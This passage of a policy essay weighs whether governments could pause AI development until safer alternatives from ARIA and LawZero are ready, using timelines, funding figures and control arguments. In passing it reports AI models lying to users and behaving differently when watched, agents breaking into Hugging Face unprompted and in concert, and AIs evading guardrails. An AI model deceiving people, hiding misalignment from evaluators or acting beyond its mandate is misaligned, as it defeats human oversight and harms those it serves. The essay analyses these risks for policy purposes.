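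The second reason follows from the model in his 2024 thesis. In its 10-year example, governments cooperated only if they thought the risk of an accident was at least 34 percent, or 9 percent if they cared much more about the distant future. Dalrymple now puts the total risk of catastrophe below 5 percent, down from over 70 percent in 2022, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Governments that shared his current estimate would race in this example, because it is below both thresholds.

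He explained his optimism in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture in January 2026, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* He had come to think that the most efficient way to make an AI capable also teaches it human moral concepts, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Much of his evidence came from long conversations with the models, and he admitted that he would have found this suspicious in 2024. He agreed that models still often try to deceive their users. Alfour thought that neither people nor AI had discovered a general concept of goodness, and that chatbots tend to amplify what their users already believe.

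The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised other objections in August, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. Dalrymple expects customers to reject misaligned products, but Mowshowitz pointed out that people kept using OpenAI's o3 model even though it often lied, because it was the best at reasoning. He added that a 95 percent chance of aligned AI would not reduce the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent, since obedient AIs working for competing owners could still displace people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is also more worried than Dalrymple. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

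Dalrymple's low estimate of the risk is therefore weak evidence that a pause is unnecessary. His view of the politics is more persuasive, because he spent years trying to make such an agreement possible. It also doesn't depend on his being right about alignment, because governments that believe the risk is low will behave as his model predicts even if they are wrong.

He still worries about the speed of change. In the same month as the debate with Alfour, he warned that time to prepare for advanced AI was running out and predicted that AI would be able to do a full day of research and development work by late 2026, as reported in Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and a larger number of well-behaved systems to defend against them. The programme's tools would help the well-behaved systems prove to one another that their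 work is reliable.

Dalrymple thought a major warning, different in kind from ordinary misuse, could still make a slowdown possible. The Hugging Face break-in was different in kind, because nobody had told the agents to do it, but it did little lasting damage and no government ordered a halt in response. He also thought the United States and China could agree to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models and provide access only through filters that block dangerous requests. Such an agreement would need no new kind of AI, but it would leave both countries free to keep developing more powerful systems.

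### LawZero's millions

Scientist AI has a similar problem with time, and LawZero, which is developing it, has much less money than its competitors. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. Training a full-sized frontier model by its method would cost billions. If the cost were $2 billion, $35 million would pay for less than 2 percent, and LawZero would need six years to raise enough even if its funds doubled every year.

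In July the Montreal team had about 40 employees and wanted 100 within a year, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). It was also asking the Canadian government for money, partly to pay for computing power. Good results from its cheaper experiments on small models would not give governments a replacement for the AI that a pause would take away.

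Bengio responds to the objection that a safer alternative could arrive too late by arguing that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try every promising approach, even without a guarantee of success. He thinks it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current models.

This is a strong argument for funding LawZero. If the project had only a one in a hundred chance of removing a 1 percent risk of eight billion deaths, it would save 800,000 lives on average. But a government deciding when to halt AI development needs an estimate of when the alternative is likely to be ready, and Bengio's argument doesn't include one.

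If ordinary safety methods succeeded, it would matter less if LawZero's alternative arrived late, so the people who expect those methods to fail have the most reason to worry about its timing. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told Patriquin that his staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

### The nine-year gap

Dalrymple's original plan allowed up to 15 years for the safe path, so a path that began in 2024 could take until 2039. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, expects superintelligence around 2030 if nothing intervenes. Only a slowdown could close that gap of about nine years.

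Suppose that a slowdown begins at the start of 2027. Three years of normal progress would then remain before superintelligence, and they would have to last for twelve. AI could therefore advance at only a quarter of its normal speed. Starting later would require a much sharper slowdown:

| Slowdown begins | Normal progress left before superintelligence | Years it must last | Speed AI can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
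| 2027 | 3 years | 12 | 25% |
| 2028 | 2 years | 11 | 18% |
| 2029 | 1 year | 10 | 10% |
| 2030 | None | 9 | 0% |

Faster work on the alternative would also help. If people doubled the speed of that work and halved the speed of AI development from 2027, the alternative would be ready in 2033, just as superintelligence arrived.

The dates for the safe path and for superintelligence are both uncertain. Dalrymple thought the safe path could take at most fifteen years, and he expected the first demonstrations around 2028. Forecasts of superintelligence vary even more. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. If the safe path finished in 2039, it would be six years ahead of superintelligence that arrived in 2045, but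 eleven years behind superintelligence that arrived in 2028.

If governments refuse to halt AI until a safer alternative is ready, superintelligence will probably arrive first. But the alternative may be ready in time only if governments have already slowed AI. In that case, either somebody has to persuade them to act before the alternative exists, or the alternative has to become useful without a long pause.

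### Acting before the alternative is ready

Governments could begin with a short halt. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in August 2026 without a safer alternative, so a halt of weeks or months evidently doesn't require one. Mowshowitz imagines people in 2020 being offered a much lower risk of catastrophe in return for using only models three months behind the frontier. He thinks almost anyone should accept, because they would get the same future three months later.

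He would slow AI by limiting training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models, not by delaying public releases.

A one-year halt would move superintelligence from 2030 to 2031 and shorten the nine-year gap to eight. A short halt therefore helps only if governments extend it or learn something from it. If they stopped development from 2027 to 2029, they could see LawZero's first products, planned for 2027, and the final results of ARIA's programme before deciding what to do next. The halt would fail if it lapsed before those results were available, or if companies spent it preparing to race.

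A credible research plan might persuade governments to continue. But it would need an estimate of how long the safe path will take, and experts have disagreed widely about that. When Dalrymple estimated five to ten years in 2022, Connor Leahy of Conjecture thought 30 to 60 was more likely. If the path took as long as Leahy expected and brought little benefit along the way, both players in Dalrymple's model would prefer to race.

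ARIA also showed how easily a plan can change when it dropped the machine-learning phase after a few conversations. That was probably good management, since the money had a better use, but a government that had joined a pause because of that phase would have lost part of its reason to stay. To support a treaty, a plan would need several funders who could not easily withdraw and intermediate goals that other countries could check. Even then, a few missed goals could convince one government that the end date was unrealistic, giving it more reason to cheat.

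Governments could instead require companies to meet a safety standard and let them work out how, as American lawmakers did with car emissions before most cars had catalytic converters. Companies would then spend their own money on alternatives. Mowshowitz thinks the leading companies should fund very different kinds of AI anyway, which would cost them almost nothing relative to their size.

Such a rule fails if officials can't tell whether a model meets the standard. Mowshowitz opposes laws that prescribe or forbid particular training methods. He expects that governments would be too slow to correct a bad requirement, and that companies would get around a ban by using methods more dangerous than the banned one. He would make developers strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. This would leave companies free to choose their methods,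 but liability applies only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is extinction.

Delays could also defeat the rule. The full American limits on car exhaust took effect at least five years late. If AI companies had until 2028 to meet a standard and won a similar delay, they would not have to comply until 2033. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, that would be three years too late to make it safe. To prevent this, the rule would have to halt dangerous development until a company met the standard, so the halt would still come before the safer alternative.

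### Making the alternative useful sooner

AI can speed up safety research, but it speeds up the rest of AI research too. If it doubled the pace of both from 2027, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028 and the safe path would be finished in 2033. The gap would shrink from nine years to four and a half. It would close only if the speedup in safety research were four times the speedup in work on more powerful AI.

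Some safety research may gain that much, especially writing proofs that a simple program can check. ARIA plans to publish its tools so that AI companies can use them to train models to write correct proofs. But Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Most alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Dalrymple said in July that it could soon be safe to let AI take over this research too, perhaps before the end of 2026. Bengio is much warier of relying on untrusted models, because a model might only pretend to be honest. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher similarly warns that as models get better at recognising when people are watching them, experiments reveal less about how they would behave unwatched, and they will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. The researcher thinks slowing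 AI down will not solve this problem by itself. If a model that only seemed aligned did the safety research, it could give people a convincing method that doesn't work.

Dalrymple would reduce this danger by having many AIs work together. If each of 20 AIs had a one in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on a given day, he argued, a majority would never do so at once. That is true if they fail independently, since the chance of 11 or more failing on the same day would be less than one in 10²⁷. But if all 20 shared a flaw with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing each day, it would have about a 31 percent chance of appearing within a year. He recommends using models from different companies partly for this reason. Separate AIs don't always act independently, though, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together.

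The quickest way to make an alternative useful is to add parts of it to existing models. LawZero plans to start with its guardrail and hopes to work with firms such as Cohere, a Canadian developer. ARIA's verified software could protect a power grid regardless of which AI attacks it. Dalrymple also suggests proving that an automated factory will produce only protective masks for a pandemic, which is much easier than proving that a general-purpose AI is safe. Some of these components could be ready before 2030 without a pause.

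Guardrails can help only if the danger passes through something that people have thought to protect, and if companies switch them on. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors before the Hugging Face break-in. A more capable AI might also find a way around a guardrail that works well on today's models.

Companies might use safer components as an argument against a pause. To prevent this, a government could require those components for running AI agents, while still banning systems too powerful for the available protections. Companies would then have a reason to improve the protections, and the ban would not have to wait for those improvements.
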